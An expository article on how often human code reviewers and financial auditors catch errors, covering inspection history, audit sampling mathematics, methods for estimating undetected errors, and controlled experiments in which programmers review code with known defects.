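# How much human reviewers catch: detection rates in code review and audit sampling

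## What a detection rate measures and why it is hard to know

Organisations that delegate work usually have another person check it. Software companies ask colleagues to read new code before it goes into a product, and companies with outside investors hire auditors to examine their accounts. Estimating how many errors remain after the check requires a detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that reviewers find. Researchers have tried to measure this share in software and auditing since the 1970s, but it is hard to do because normally nobody knows how many errors the work contained.

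### What code reviewers and auditors do

Code review started out as a rather formal procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM ran reviews called inspections. An inspection involves about four people, who serve as moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), designer, coder and tester. They first study the material alone. Then they meet, and one of them, usually the coder, explains the logic in his own words, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They record and classify each error but do not try to solve it during the meeting. The moderator writes a report within a day and later checks that the author has fixed everything on it.

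Most software teams now use a lighter process called modern code review. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and colleagues comment on it in an online tool before anyone merges it. Reviewers inspect the changed lines, verify that tests cover them and read the associated ticket, which describes the problem to be solved, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). The ticket may be the only evidence a reviewer has of what the change is meant to do. The main reason people give for code review is still to find defects. A defect is a flaw that makes software do, or risk doing, something other than what is wanted. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a Microsoft survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers in which finding defects ranked first.

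An auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on a company's financial statements as a whole. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1101* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that the statements are free of material misstatement. Another PCAOB standard, *AS 2810*, defines a misstatement as a difference between what a company reports and what the accounting rules require, whether in amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. A misstatement can come from error or fraud, and it is material if a reasonable investor would probably have cared about it.

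Auditors rarely examine everything. They check individually the items in which a single error could be serious, and they sample the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* distinguishes two risks in this work. Sampling risk is the chance that the selected items do not represent the whole. Non-sampling risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has examined, or choosing a test that cannot detect the error. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will not reveal debts that the company never entered. Code reviewers face mostly non-sampling risk because, in principle, they read the whole change.

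### Errors found, divided by errors present

The detection rate is the number of errors a review finds divided by the number present when the review began. False alarms do not count as errors found. Fagan called this ratio "error detection efficiency." In his example, an inspection finds 10 errors in a module, and if inspections of that kind are 50% efficient, about 10 errors remain. That estimate depends on the 50%, which he assumed. At 20%, the same 10 findings would mean that 40 errors remain, and at 80%, two or three.

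Reviewers' own records supply only the numerator of the detection rate, the number of errors caught. Caster, Massey and Wright (2000), in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, showed how much trouble this had caused in auditing research. Over two decades, researchers had studied accounting errors chiefly through auditors' working papers, which contain only the errors that auditors detected. Most of these studies assumed that the undetected errors were few or similar to the detected ones.

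The errors recorded in audit working papers may not be representative of the errors that exist. In several experiments, researchers planted errors in account balances and then asked customers to confirm what they owed, a standard audit procedure. In one experiment from 1990, customers detected and reported only 47% of the planted errors. They were also more likely to report a balance that was too high than one that was too low. So when working papers show that errors in customer debts are mostly overstatements, part of the pattern may come from which errors customers report. Caster and colleagues also noted that an auditor who wrongly judges a client to be low-risk plans fewer tests and finds fewer errors, which then appears to confirm the judgement. The same thing happens in code review when a programmer skims a module because it looks simple.

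Researchers have five ways of getting at the missing total:

- In a known-defect experiment they give reviewers material whose errors they already know, usually because they planted them.
- In a project history they add the errors that testers or users found later to those the review found.
- With the overlap method they compare the lists of reviewers who worked independently, and estimate from the shared entries how many errors are on nobody's list.
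- In a re-examination a second and stricter reviewer goes over the same material, and the combined findings stand in for the total.
- In a natural experiment they use an outside event that changes the scrutiny for reasons unrelated to the work itself, such as the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors.

Project histories tend to overstate detection rates, because the total leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet. Fagan's best-known figure, a detection rate of 82%, comes from the history of one program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit testing found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use found none, which gives 38 out of 46. Any errors still undiscovered after six months would make the true rate lower. Project histories can also understate the rate if the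 later count includes errors that programmers introduced after the review.

The overlap method also usually overstates detection rates. Reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors, so their lists overlap heavily and the method underestimates how many errors remain. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which tested the method under its name from wildlife counting, found substantial underestimation. It also found no model sufficiently accurate with fewer than four inspectors, and pull requests seldom get that many reviewers.

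The more errors the second reviewer misses, the more a re-examination overstates the first reviewer's detection rate. The PCAOB acknowledges in its sampling standard that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still fail to detect a material misstatement. If the second reviewer counts matters of taste as errors, the re-examination understates the first reviewer's rate. Natural experiments also overstate the rate, because the new scrutiny misses errors too, and the organisations affected may be unlike others, which can bias the figure in either direction.

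Only the known-defect experiment has an exact denominator, at least for the planted errors, but those errors may not resemble the ones people make unprompted. Crude planted errors raise the detection rate, and so does telling participants there are errors to find. Unfamiliar material and having no colleague to ask probably lower it. On balance, published rates seem more likely to be too high than too low, but there is no set amount to subtract to correct them.

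Knowing the total also doesn't help if the researchers' choice of material determines the detection rate. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on bugs from real pull requests and reported that humans alone catch 50% of them. The benchmark gives equal weight to bugs that humans caught before merging and bugs found afterwards, so the human score had to be 50%. The best AI model's score of 71.9% is likewise an equally weighted average of 79.6% on the bugs humans had caught and 64.2% on those they had missed.

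### Three figures that are not detection rates

Defects found per thousand lines of code is the oldest of the substitutes. One of Fagan's tables ranks a module called Echo as the most error-prone, with 4 errors in 128 lines, or 31 per thousand. That density could reflect bad code or careful inspectors. If a team starts reading more carefully, its defect density will rise even though its product is improving. Fagan said the ranking holds only if the detection rate was fairly constant from one inspection to the next.

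The share of review comments that concern defects can also be mistaken for a detection rate. Beller and colleagues found that 75% of the comments in modern code review were about maintainability (naming, structure, readability) and 25% about how the program functions, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025). This split doesn't show how many functional defects reviewers miss, because a reviewer who caught every functional defect in a change and made three remarks about naming for each one would produce the same split. The terminology adds to the confusion, because some researchers count maintainability problems as defects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) uses the term "evolvability defects" and puts them at 75% of the defects that code review detects.

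The proportions are reversed for an automated reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified the comments of CodeRabbit, an AI review tool, and found that 75.9% were functional. This figure describes the tool's comments and does not show that it catches three times as many functional defects as people do. Developers also rejected 56.2% of the functional comments. A lack of comments is hard to interpret too. Earlier studies cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that 64.7% of pull requests received no comments, which could mean that the changes were clean or that nobody read them.

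In auditing, newspapers report the share of inspected audits with deficiencies. PCAOB inspectors review a selection of each large firm's audits every year. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that they found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. These percentages measure how often auditors gathered too little evidence for their opinion, which may still have been right, and not the share of misstatements that auditors miss. The inspection procedure is also far from a count of errors. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 of the firm's 64 audits because they looked risky, read only parts of each, and had no direct access to the companies' books.

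The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that just one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This supports the point that a deficiency in an audit is not the same as a misstatement in the accounts, but it is weak evidence that the other accounts were correct, given how little the inspectors could see.

The share also depends on who is inspecting. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, put the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. He thinks a laxer regulator is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement at all four firms, but admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential.

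A similar mistake of units occurs in software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of the Mozilla project as showing that 54% of code reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved. Even taken at face value, that is the share of reviews that missed bugs, not the share of bugs missed, so a review that caught nine bugs out of ten would still count toward the 54%.

### Slips and misunderstandings

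A detection rate counts together errors with very different causes. Some are slips, where the person doing the work had the right aim but made a mistake in carrying it out. Others are delegated misunderstandings, where the person or system doing the work misread what the delegator wanted and may then have done the wrong task flawlessly.

Fagan published part of the error list from one code inspection, which contains a plausible example of each. The program processed people's names. In one error, a checking routine runs one time too few, which looks like a slip. In another, the design doesn't allow for a period in a last name. A coder could follow that design exactly, and the program would still mishandle a customer called St. John. The inspectors graded the first error as major and the second as minor.

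Accounting offers the same contrast. Suppose a company wants its bookkeepers to record a sale when the customer receives the goods. One bookkeeper types $4,500 for an invoice of $5,400. Another thinks a sale counts from the day the order arrives, and records every order on that day, correct to the cent. An auditor who compares the ledger with the invoices will see the typing error at once, but the second bookkeeper's entries will all match the orders. To find that problem, the auditor needs the delivery records and some reason to think that the delivery date matters. Once auditors have found a misstatement, the PCAOB asks them to consider whether it arose from "misunderstanding of instructions" or from carelessness.

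The distinction changes which risk matters. A bookkeeper who misunderstood the instruction repeats the error in every entry it affects, so almost any sample will include some of these errors, and the risk is that the auditor will examine them and see nothing wrong. The distinction also affects the denominator of the detection rate. Researchers who count errors against a written specification will leave out a misunderstanding that got into the specification itself. If the reviewers don't find it either, the detection rate is the same as if it did not exist. A project history can still reveal it later, if a user complains that the program does the wrong thing.

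## What the mathematics of sampling promises, and what it assumes

Auditors routinely draw conclusions about thousands of entries from a sample of a few dozen. The arithmetic behind this works well for errors that an auditor recognises on sight, but it doesn't account for those that an auditor examines and mistakes for correct entries.

### How auditors decide how much to check

Planning starts from the audit risk model:

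audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material misstatement remains when the audit ends. Inherent risk is the chance that one arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. Auditors can only assess inherent and control risk, but they can lower detection risk by doing more work. Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100% and thinks the company's controls would stop half of all material misstatements. Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

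The standards leave the acceptable level of audit risk to the auditor's judgement. Five percent is a common rule of thumb (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Audit Quality*).

The PCAOB splits detection risk into two parts in an appendix to its sampling standard, AS 2315: the risk that analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's sales with last year's, miss a misstatement, and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. If analytical procedures would miss 30% of misstatements in the example above, the tests of individual items may miss as many as 33%, since 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. An auditor who relies on neither controls nor analytical procedures needs tests of individual items that miss no more than 5%.

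Each risk in the formula is conditional on the earlier checks having failed. The last term, for example, is the chance that item tests miss a misstatement that both the controls and the analytical procedures have missed. That chance may be well above average, because a misstatement that got past two checks is probably not obvious.

Auditors also need to set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest misstatement an account can contain, in combination with misstatements elsewhere, without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. Auditors in many countries outside the United States follow the international standard ISA 530. According to the UK edition, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, tolerable misstatement should also leave a margin for undetected misstatements. Neither standard prescribes a sample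 size, but ISA 530 requires one large enough to reduce sampling risk "to an acceptably low level."

### Sixty dollars out of ten million

Suppose a company's sales ledger totals $10 million and the auditor sets tolerable misstatement at $500,000, or 5% of the total. The auditor has no other evidence about the ledger, expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, meaning that if the ledger is wrong by $500,000, the sample should have a 95% chance of containing an error.

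The usual method is monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor draws individual dollars and each dollar has an equal chance of selection. The auditor then examines the whole invoice to which a selected dollar belongs, so a $50,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $5,000 one. For 95% confidence with no expected errors, the sample size is the ledger total divided by tolerable misstatement, times a factor of 3.0:

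$10,000,000 ÷ $500,000 × 3.0 = 60

The factor comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the dollars is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn dollars include none of the wrong ones is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. With p at 5%, n has to be 60, or 59 without the approximation. The number of invoices hardly matters, so a ledger with 2 million invoices needs the same 60 draws as one with 20,000, provided the two dollar amounts are the same.

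Auditors often sample at fixed intervals. Here they would pick a random starting point and then take every 166,667th dollar, so any invoice of at least $166,667 is certain to be in the sample.

If 5% of the dollars are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one wrong dollar is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The sample will contain three on average, but one is enough to change the conclusion. One completely wrong invoice raises the factor from 3.0 to about 4.7, and at 95% confidence the auditor can no longer rule out a misstatement of up to about $790,000. If the sample no longer supports a conclusion, ISA 530 suggests that the auditor do further tests or ask management to investigate.

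The sample is only supposed to reveal that there is a problem, so this 95% is not a detection rate. If a ledger has 20,000 invoices of $500 each and 1,000 are wrong, the auditor can expect to see three of the 1,000, or 0.3%. Finding the other 997 depends on working out what the three have in common. ISA 530 says that auditors who notice that the misstatements share a feature, such as location or time period, may identify every item with that feature and test those as well.

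Monetary-unit sampling is also much better at finding overstatements than understatements. Jane Horgan, who compared several ways of drawing such samples, attributes its popularity to its focus on the items with the greatest potential for major overstatement. An unrecorded sale adds no dollars to the records being sampled, so the sample can't include it. The PCAOB therefore advises looking for missing sales in shipping documents.

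The confidence level is also easy to misread. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which examined the methods of seven large British firms, explains that auditors interpret a test at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated. The calculation actually gives the chance of drawing an error if the balance is misstated by the tolerable amount. Converting this into the probability the auditors have in mind requires an estimate of how common misstated ledgers are. If half of all such ledgers were misstated by 5% and the rest were clean, a ledger that produced a clean sample would still have a 4% chance of being misstated. If only one ledger in ten were misstated, the chance would be about half a percent. In these cases the auditors' interpretation is too pessimistic, provided they recognise every error they draw.

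### Errors that the auditor examines and does not recognise

Both standards define sampling risk as the risk that an auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same auditor would have reached by applying the same procedure to every item. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose guide most of the firms in the FRC's review use as a foundation, treats the word "representative" similarly. In its *Audit Sampling* (2017), the word often means that the sample results are believed to match what examining all the items "in the same way" would have shown. So the 95% measures how well the sample stands in for a full examination by the same person. An auditor who would have noticed no errors in all 20,000 invoices will also notice none in a sample of 60, even if some of those invoices contain errors.

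Failure to recognize an error is part of non-sampling risk, for which ISA 530 gives no number. In the appendix to its standard, the PCAOB assumes that this risk is negligible, given the firm's quality controls. Elsewhere in the standard, it says that adequate planning, supervision and proper conduct of the firm's practice can reduce the risk to a negligible level. The standard contains no measurements to support this. An amended version of the passage on planning and supervision takes effect on December 15, 2026, the same day as QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard on firms' quality control. Prickett (2026) confirmed the starting date of QC 1000 in November, in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

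To see how much the assumption matters, suppose the auditor recognises only half of the wrong invoices. This figure is arbitrary, but researchers have measured actual rates by giving auditors work with known errors. The consequences depend on why the auditor misses the other half.

The misses may be independent lapses of attention, where the auditor knows what a wrong invoice looks like but overlooks each one with a probability of 50%. In effect, 2.5% of the dollars are detectably wrong instead of 5%, so the chance of noticing at least one error in a sample of 60 is 1 − 0.975^60, or about 78%. The auditor can make up for these lapses by drawing more items, and a sample of 120 brings the chance back to 95%.

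Now suppose the errors arise because the bookkeeper records each sale on the day the order arrives, and the company had not delivered some of the goods by the end of the year. An auditor who knows to check the delivery date will recognise every wrong invoice in the sample, while one who doesn't will recognise none. If the auditor is equally likely to be either kind, the chance of detection is half of 95%, or about 48%, and it cannot exceed 50% however large the sample.

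| Dollars drawn | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises each error with 50% probability, independently | Auditor recognises all errors or none, with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 53% | 39% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 95% | 49.9% |
| 240 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 50.0% |

An average recognition rate is therefore not enough to predict how well an audit will work. The auditor with lapses of attention and the auditor who may not know the delivery rule both recognise 50% of wrong invoices on average, but only the first benefits much from a larger sample. A clean sample is also more reassuring from the first auditor. If half of all ledgers are wrong, the chance that a ledger is wrong despite a clean sample is 18% with independent lapses and 34% in the all-or-nothing case, compared with 4% with perfect recognition.

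Most real errors probably fall in between. Even an auditor who knows the delivery rule will sometimes misread a date, and one who doesn't may become suspicious when a December sale has a January delivery note. But typing errors should be closer to independent lapses, and misunderstandings of the rules closer to all or nothing.

### Adding reviewers

The same mathematics applies when several people check the same work. If each reviewer finds a given error with probability d, and their failures are independent, then k reviewers together find it with probability

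1 − (1 − d)^k

With d at 50%, two reviewers find 75% of the errors and four find 94%. This optimistic calculation is the reason for adding another reviewer whenever reviewers miss an error.

The formula overestimates detection if reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each reviewer finds 80% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 20%. A single reviewer still finds 50% overall. But two reviewers find 66% instead of the 75% the formula predicts, and four find 79% instead of 94%, because the extra reviewers mostly find easy errors that others have already found. In the extreme case, every reviewer finds the same half of the errors, and detection stays at 50% however many reviewers are added.

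Reviewers can also do better than the formula predicts if their blind spots differ. If one sees the half of the errors that the other cannot, together they find everything. The choice of a second reviewer therefore matters more than the formula implies. In the sales example, having a second auditor with an independent 50% chance of knowing the delivery rule re-examine the same 60 invoices would raise the chance of detection from 48% to 72%, whereas doubling the first auditor's sample would add only two percentage points. A second auditor who learned the job from the same misleading manual would add nothing. Les Hatton's experiment with pairs of code inspectors provides direct evidence on how far real reviewers depart from independence.

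The audit risk model has the same weakness, since it also multiplies the failure rates of successive checks. Suppose a supervisor approves every sale and normally catches half of the bookkeeper's errors. An auditor might then set control risk at 50% and test a smaller sample. But if the supervisor and the bookkeeper both wrongly believe that a sale counts from the day of the order, the supervisor will catch none of the resulting errors. The true control risk for those errors is 100%, which does not justify a smaller sample.

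### How auditors sample in practice

One survey that might have shown how auditors choose their samples can't be used because it was retracted. Thomas Hall, James Hunton and Bethane Jo Pierce had studied sampling practices in public accounting, industry and government, and Management And Accounting Web lists the retraction of their article in the September 2015 issue of *Accounting Horizons*. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports that Hunton's university concluded he had fabricated data in two other papers, and that the American Accounting Association retracted 25 more, citing the pattern of misconduct and the co-authors' inability to supply data. The association found no evidence that the co-authors knew of the misconduct.

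The best remaining survey is small but covers most of the market for large audits. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) put open-ended questions to sampling experts at the head offices of the Big Four and two other international firms. Four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods for testing amounts, mainly monetary-unit sampling. For tests of controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment, the firms split evenly between statistical and non-statistical methods, and the settings they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The answers describe official policy, which may differ from what staff do in the field.

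The firms' policies allow very different amounts of testing. For tests of amounts, the lowest confidence level a firm would accept ranged from 30% to 63%, and the highest was 95% or 96% at every firm. The expert who gave the 30% figure said it was appropriate when inherent and control risk are low and analytical procedures are effective. In the $10 million ledger, a confidence level of 30% would require 8 items instead of 60. This reduction is consistent with the audit risk model, but it means auditors can omit seven-eighths of the sample because of their judgements about other evidence.

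The firms differ much less once those judgements are fixed. For its thematic review, the FRC gave seven firms' sample-size calculators the same case: a balance of £31.5 million, £1.2 million used in place of tolerable misstatement, significant risk and no assurance from other work. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items, and the 3.0 formula gives 79.

When the FRC reviewed sampling in eight ongoing inspections and earlier inspection findings, it found most of the problems in these judgements. Audit teams that relied on other procedures to reduce their samples usually did not explain why those procedures justified the reduction. Several overestimated the evidence from those procedures and selected too few items to support a conclusion, although in two instances teams selected more than they needed. A research synthesis by Elder et al. also reports evidence that auditors may underestimate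 risk in order to reduce testing, though some of the research it covers predates the current standards.

An example in the FRC's review shows how easily such credit can become too generous. An auditor needs 90% confidence and reaches it by adding 60% from controls to 30% from a sample. Under the audit risk model, the auditor should instead multiply the chances that each misses a misstatement, 40% and 70%. The combined chance of missing it is then 28%, so the auditor has 72% confidence. Adding the percentages would be correct only if the controls and the sample never caught the same misstatement. To reach 90%, the sample would have to provide 75% confidence, which for the $10 million ledger means testing 28 items instead of 8. The example is generic, and the firms' calculators may well combine evidence differently. The FRC also warns that confidence levels cannot easily be assigned to procedures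 with no statistical basis.

ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, says in *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling* that its monitors regularly find auditors capping their sample sizes, which large firms generally no longer allow. Capping the sample in the worked example at 25 items would cut the chance of finding an error from 95% to 72%, assuming the auditor recognises every error drawn.

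The calculation also requires random selection, but the standards permit haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system while trying to avoid bias. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection for tests of amounts, and three of them did not require a larger sample when auditors used it. The FRC found audit files that described haphazardly chosen samples as random. People may avoid entries that look tedious to check, and a larger sample does not remove a bias that affects every pick. Hall, Herron and colleagues, in research from 2001 that did not involve Hunton, advised auditors to use random selection for critical applications.

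An auditor who finds an error in the sample can still misjudge what it implies. In the worked example, each selected dollar stands for $166,667, so a completely fictitious invoice for $2,000 represents a possible misstatement of $166,667. One of the experts told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes fail to make this projection because the error in the sample is small. Another said that "most auditors cannot manually recalculate the projection." Software can calculate it, but only for errors the team decides to include.

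Auditors may leave an error out when projecting sample results to the population if they consider it an anomaly, meaning that it is demonstrably not representative of errors in the population. ISA 530 reserves this for "extremely rare" circumstances and requires auditors to do additional work to reach a high degree of certainty. One firm in the survey prohibited the practice. The expert at another said that it happened less than half of the time and that teams didn't need to consult anyone outside the team about it. Excluding an error is especially risky when it comes from a misunderstanding that affects many entries. If 1,000 sales were recorded early, the first one an auditor notices may look like an isolated slip, and correcting only that entry would leave the other 999 in the ledger.

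Elder et al. also report that more recent studies find low error rates in many of the populations that auditors sample. This is reassuring because weaknesses in sampling do less harm when accounts contain few errors. But these rates count only the errors that auditors recognised. If a bookkeeper recorded many sales under the wrong rule, and the auditors shared the bookkeeper's misunderstanding, the reported error rate would still be low.

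## Experiments in which programmers review code with known defects

Programmers who review short programs with known defects find about half of the defects on average, close to the recognition rate assumed in the sampling examples. But in two security experiments, the share of reviewers who found a particular flaw on a first reading ranged from 3% to 68%, depending largely on the flaw and whether anyone had told them to look for that kind of problem.

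### Reading code compared with running it

The best-known experiment of this type, reported in Basili and Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), compared reading a program with testing it. The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The professionals had ten years of experience on average. Each participant worked on three of these four programs: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a collection of list operations and a bibliography database. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made all the faults in two of the programs, and the researchers had added some of those in the other two.

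Participants used a different method on each program:

- Code readers worked out what each small piece of the program does, combined these pieces into a description of the whole, and compared the description with the written specification.
- Functional testers chose inputs on the basis of the specification, ran the program and checked the output.
- Structural testers chose inputs that would make the program execute every statement at least once, and then checked the output against the specification.

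The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby considered a worst case for the readers. Participants spent an average of 3.3 hours per program, ranging from half an hour to 14 hours.

Code readers found 54% of the faults, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. Among the professionals, code reading beat the average of the two testing methods by 16 percentage points, which puts its detection rate at roughly 60%. This surprised the professionals, who mainly used functional testing at work and thought it the most effective. *A comparison of software verification techniques*, NASA's summary of the experiment, concluded that code reading detects the most errors at the lowest cost.

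Individual participants found anywhere from none to all of a program's faults, and experience explained little of the difference. The eight most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 3.9 for the junior professionals. But across all 74 participants, the correlation between years of experience and faults found was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation.

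The professionals also overestimated how many faults they had found. After each session they guessed, on average, that they had found 75% of the faults. They had actually found 50%, so twice as many remained as they thought. Code readers' guesses correlated strongly with their results (0.79), while functional testers' guesses were unrelated to theirs. A code reader's doubts about a review are therefore probably justified, but a confident code reader may still have missed many faults.

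Testers also overlooked errors visible in the program's output. Their inputs exposed 68% of the faults, but they reported only 70% of those. In auditing terms, the unreported 30% is non-sampling risk. Some of these omissions may have been deliberate. One of the 34 faults was a spelling mistake in an error message, "word to long", and fewer than one in five code readers reported it. The others may have missed it or thought it wasn't worth mentioning.

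### Why the replications disagree

Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times and obtained contradictory results. *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques* (Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo, 2017) lists 17 experiments in this family, including Basili and Selby's three rounds. Only Basili and Selby's last round used professionals. Code reading beat both testing methods in that round. It did about as well as testing in several student experiments and worse in a series of Spanish ones.

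*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest series of these experiments, with eight replications and 455 students in Spain and Uruguay. Six of the replications included code reading. The programs were 146 to 209 lines long, with seven faults each. Students who read the code found 47% of the faults on average, compared with 79% and 78% for the two testing methods.

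Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues counted a fault as found by a tester if the tester's inputs would make it show up in the output, whether or not the tester noticed. Code readers got credit only for faults they reported. If the Spanish and Uruguayan students overlooked visible failures as often as Basili and Selby's participants did, the testing scores would fall to about 55%, the rate functional testers achieved in the original experiment. This rough correction suggests that the testing results are less contradictory than they look. The reading results (54% and 47%) were already close.

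The choice of program also made a large difference. Each program contained the same seven types of fault, and two of the three programs were alike in many respects. In all six replications, students reading the code found a much larger share of the faults in one program, which handled tree structures, than in the other two. Juristo and colleagues looked for a feature that would explain this but found none. Their best guess was that the faults planted in that program were easier to see. Faults of supposedly the same type were also easier to find in some programs than in others. The 47% therefore applies to this set of faults, and another set could easily have given a figure ten or twenty points higher or lower.

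### Thirty minutes with 62 lines of C

In Les Hatton's experiment, reported in *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (2008), industrial engineers had a strict limit of 30 minutes to inspect a 62-line C program containing 26 faults, give or take two. Individual engineers found about 53% of the faults, or 14 out of 26. Because the total is uncertain, the detection rate could be as low as 50% (14 of 28) or as high as 58% (14 of 24).

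The number of faults the engineers found per unit of time varied by a factor of ten. Checklists, the main subject of the experiment, made no significant difference. The article's z-values are 0.055 and 0.063, but recalculating them from its table of results gives about 0.85 and 0.65. A z-value expresses a difference in units of its standard error and normally has to reach about 2 to count as significant, so Hatton's conclusion still holds.

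Pairs of engineers found 76% of the faults, close to the 78% that the formula for combined reviewers predicts for two independent reviewers who each find 53%. The pairs would have done much worse if the faults had been split into easy and hard ones as sharply as in the previous section's example.

This result supports adding a second reviewer, but it comes from a single small program. A field experiment at Lucent, described later, tested the effect of the number of reviewers under working conditions.

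### Estimating the total from two lists

Hatton's pairs also make it possible to check the overlap method, because the number of faults is roughly known. Suppose a program contains n errors. The first reviewer finds a of them, the second finds b, and q errors are on both lists. If the reviewers' successes are independent, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all the errors in the program:

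q ÷ a = b ÷ n, and therefore n = ab ÷ q

The two engineers in one pair found 25 and 20 faults, 17 of which both found. The formula gives 25 × 20 ÷ 17, or about 29, which is close to the true total. However, the pair had already found 28 different faults between them, which left almost none to estimate.

In another pair, the engineers found 12 and 13 faults, with only 3 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 52 faults, twice the true total of 26. The pair had found 22 different faults, or about 85% of the total, but a manager relying on the estimate would have concluded that they had found 42% and might have ordered another inspection.

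The estimate is so unstable because its divisor is the overlap, usually the smallest of the three numbers. One more shared fault would have lowered the estimate from 52 to 39, and one fewer would have raised it to 78. With 26 faults in the program, two independent engineers with lists of this length would share six on average, and three or fewer only about 2% of the time. This pair may have been good at finding different kinds of faults, or the small overlap may have occurred by chance, as can happen when many pairs take part.

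Usually, though, the method overstates the share of errors that a review caught. In the earlier example of 100 easy and hard errors, each reviewer finds 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones. Two reviewers will have about 34 in common (32 easy and 2 hard), so the formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 errors. Together they have found 66 different errors, so their detection rate appears to be about 90% when it is really 66%. The estimate also misses any errors that neither reviewer can recognise, however many there are, because they affect none of the three numbers in the formula.

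### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues studied two specific security flaws in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), whereas the experiments above averaged over many faults. Both flaws arise because the program accepts user input without checking it. They recruited 146 participants online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. They had no time limit and did not know the experiment was about security.

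Eighty of the participants, chosen at random, received a 137-line version with a flaw called SQL injection, which is well known and covered in textbooks. The program pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type part of a command and have the database execute it. The other 66 received a 145-line version in which employees can buy extra vacation days. The program multiplies the number of days by a price but never checks that the number is positive, so an employee who asks for minus five days receives money instead of paying it.

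After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The article reports that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the injection, but this is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found the injection was three times the share who found the negative number. That is still a large difference for two flaws that a programmer can fix in much the same way. Reviewers who found the injection often said that they had seen it before or knew it from training. Those who found the negative number more often mentioned a habit of checking every input.

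General inattention doesn't seem to be the explanation. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug in the handling of an unusual case, and 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it, about the same share as for ordinary faults in the earlier experiments. Those who found the bug were not significantly more or less likely to find the vulnerability.

The warning separates two reasons for missing an error. Of the 28 reviewers who had missed the injection, 13 found it after the warning. They could recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it, and several said they had concentrated on good programming style or correctness. The warning helped only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. The other 45 reviewed about 145 lines of code twice, the second time knowing that it contained a vulnerability, and still didn't see it. Eight reviewers said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for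 the vulnerability.

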